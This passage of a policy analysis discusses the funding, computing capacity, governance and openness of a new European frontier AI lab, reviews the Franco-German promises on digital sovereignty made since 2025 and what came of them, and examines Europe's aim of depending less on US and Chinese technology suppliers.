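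Le Fil IA also reports 100 million hours of computing time a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. The site publishes AI-written articles without human review, so the figure needs confirmation. It would equal about 11,400 chips running day and night, roughly a ninth as many as the economists had proposed for their campus. At an assumed €2 an hour, the computing time would be worth €200 million a year. It is unclear whether the initial funding of more than €1 billion includes it.

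Whether this is enough depends on what the lab tries to do. CFG says that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5 times a year. At that rate, if a frontier model costs €100 million in 2026, one developed in 2028 would cost about €1.2 billion, which could use up all the lab's initial funding. But better methods can make training much cheaper, and researchers can test a new idea on many small models before they build a large one. The lab has a reasonable chance of inventing something useful, though keeping up with the largest companies on every new model would be much harder.

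It is less clear how seven states, the Commission and private backers will share control. CFG had advised the founders to avoid decisions by consensus, which is harder to reach with more members. For example, if each government independently approved 95 per cent of proposals, two governments would both approve about 90 per cent, but seven would all approve only about 70 per cent. A consensus rule could badly hurt a lab that has to move money quickly from a failed idea to a promising one.

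The founders will also have to decide how open the research should be. CFG had imagined a place for security-sensitive work with possible military uses, which would need strict secrecy. The lab launched in December is supposed to do open research. If it publishes the weights of its models, the French defence ministry could run one on Arcadia's servers without permission, but other armies could use the models too. The lab will only just have opened in mid-2027, when France hopes to have a working version of Arcadia, so the first version will have to use other models.

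### The other announcements in Paris

EFAI was one of several announcements at a Franco-Dutch meeting of politicians and company heads. Eight companies, including Airbus, Mistral, SAP and Siemens, promised to work together on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, want to build European computing capacity. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan centres for designing AI chips. In a civilian project, Airbus and Mistral, both partners in the Arcadia trial, will also use AI to develop a lower-emission aircraft.

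Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, an average of around €100 million each. The European Commission is preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could buy shares in companies that work on AI, chips or satellite links. The French presidency says the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035. That would be a little under 1 per cent of the EU's present output. The estimate comes from a government that is promoting the projects, most of which have yet to begin. The presidency also published a joint appeal, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026), which includes a section on "conditions for success".

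### Which promises of 2025 the governments kept

The July 2026 agreements continued two earlier rounds. At Toulon in August 2025, eight working groups presented a Franco-German economic agenda with flagship projects ranging from energy to digital sovereignty (Bundesregierung's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025)). Among other things, the governments promised to cooperate on cloud sovereignty and make joint proposals on competition in digital markets (MLex's *France, Germany issue joint economic agenda* (2025)). At the Berlin summit that November, they named seven areas for action and set up a task force to define what counts as a European digital service. Companies pledged more than €12 billion (Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*).

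| Promise | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit on digital sovereignty | 18 November 2025 | Held on that day |
| Memorandum on fusion research | End of 2025 | Declaration of intent signed in July 2026 |
| Joint actions on breakthrough innovation | Spring 2026 | Task force findings in June, roadmap in July, no challenge known |
| Frontier AI initiative | First quarter of 2026 | Launched in December, work to start in 2027 |
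| Common terms for digital sovereignty | No date | Joint definition published in June 2026 |
| Study of linking two supercomputers | No date | No result known |
| More than €12 billion from companies | No date | No public tally known |

The fusion entry is based on the assumption that the July declaration replaced the memorandum, which seems likely because both concern general principles of cooperation between the same ministries. The supercomputers are JUPITER in Jülich and Alice Recoque near Paris. The ministries had promised only to identify ways to link them into a "virtual" gigafactory, and the July conclusions do not mention the idea. EFAI might achieve something similar if it can use both machines.

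The Franco-German Ministerial Council welcomed "significant progress" on the Toulon agenda. That is a fair description of the meetings and papers, most of which the governments delivered on time or a few months late. They found it harder to create new organisations or move money. Clause (h) of the defence declaration calls for a study, which their record suggests they could produce, but the study would then have to lead to an organisation with a budget.

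The Toulon agenda also includes a small-scale example of how the backbone could work. France and Germany have separate office software for their civil servants, La Suite numérique and openDesk, and CADE's *France and Germany unite on digital sovereignty, AI, quantum and cloud technologies* includes both among the digital promises. The two governments can cooperate without either giving up its own product. Germany would like the same arrangement for command software, where a failed connection would do far more harm than one between two word processors.

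### Less dependence on whom?

The words "United States" and "China" do not appear in the Ministerial Council's conclusions. The governments want to "significantly reduce dependencies on non-European tech suppliers", which would also cover chips from Taiwan or memory from South Korea. They say that sovereignty should preserve open markets and "cooperation with trusted international partners", whom they do not identify. They also "will continue partnering with leading nations in digitalization and AI". Since the United States leads in AI, the governments are apparently promising to depend less on American companies while continuing to work with them.

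These aims are compatible if Europe keeps buying American products but makes sure it could manage without them, though they conflict when a ministry has to choose one supplier for a contract. Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* reports that at Toulon Macron praised agreement with Germany on a "European preference" for certain strategic industries, including in public procurement, but the AI clauses of July contain no such preference.

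Press reports name the two countries much more readily. Telecompaper describes EFAI as part of efforts to rely less on "US and Chinese providers", and Ostfriesen-Zeitung writes in a photo caption that the EU wants to end its dependence on the USA and China in AI. In *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance*, the German news agency dpa stays closer to the official language, writing that the IRIS² satellites are to reduce dependence on "other suppliers". Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) connects the French and German governments' appeal at a Paris technology fair in June to the American order that had just cut off access to Anthropic's newest models.

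Politicians are also more direct in speeches. In Paris in December, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had begun to "restrict access to advanced technologies" over the past year. The research ministries had also named both countries in their Toulon papers, but as "leading players" whom France and Germany hoped to meet as equals. That describes competitors, and catching up with a competitor doesn't require a country to stop buying its chips.

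Europe also depends on the United States and China for different things. It buys AI models, cloud services and chips from the United States. It depends on China most for materials, above all the rare-earth magnets that drones and electric motors need. France and Germany agreed in a separate clause to set up a round table of company heads on the supply of these magnets. The round table could help companies place joint orders large enough to justify opening a mine.

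Nobody will be able to say whether dependence has fallen "significantly", because the governments gave neither a starting figure nor a target. Even the foreign share of spending could mislead. If European governments doubled their spending on cloud services from €100 million to €200 million while the share going to foreign companies fell from 80 to 70 per cent, ministers could announce progress although payments to those companies had risen from €80 million to €140 million. A better test would be how many important services could keep running for a year without new foreign deliveries.

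By that test, EFAI would help with models but very little with hardware. JUPITER and Alice Recoque rely on American AI chips, and the chip design centres announced in Paris will need years to produce an alternative. Even then, the chips would have to be manufactured, and the most advanced factories are in Taiwan.
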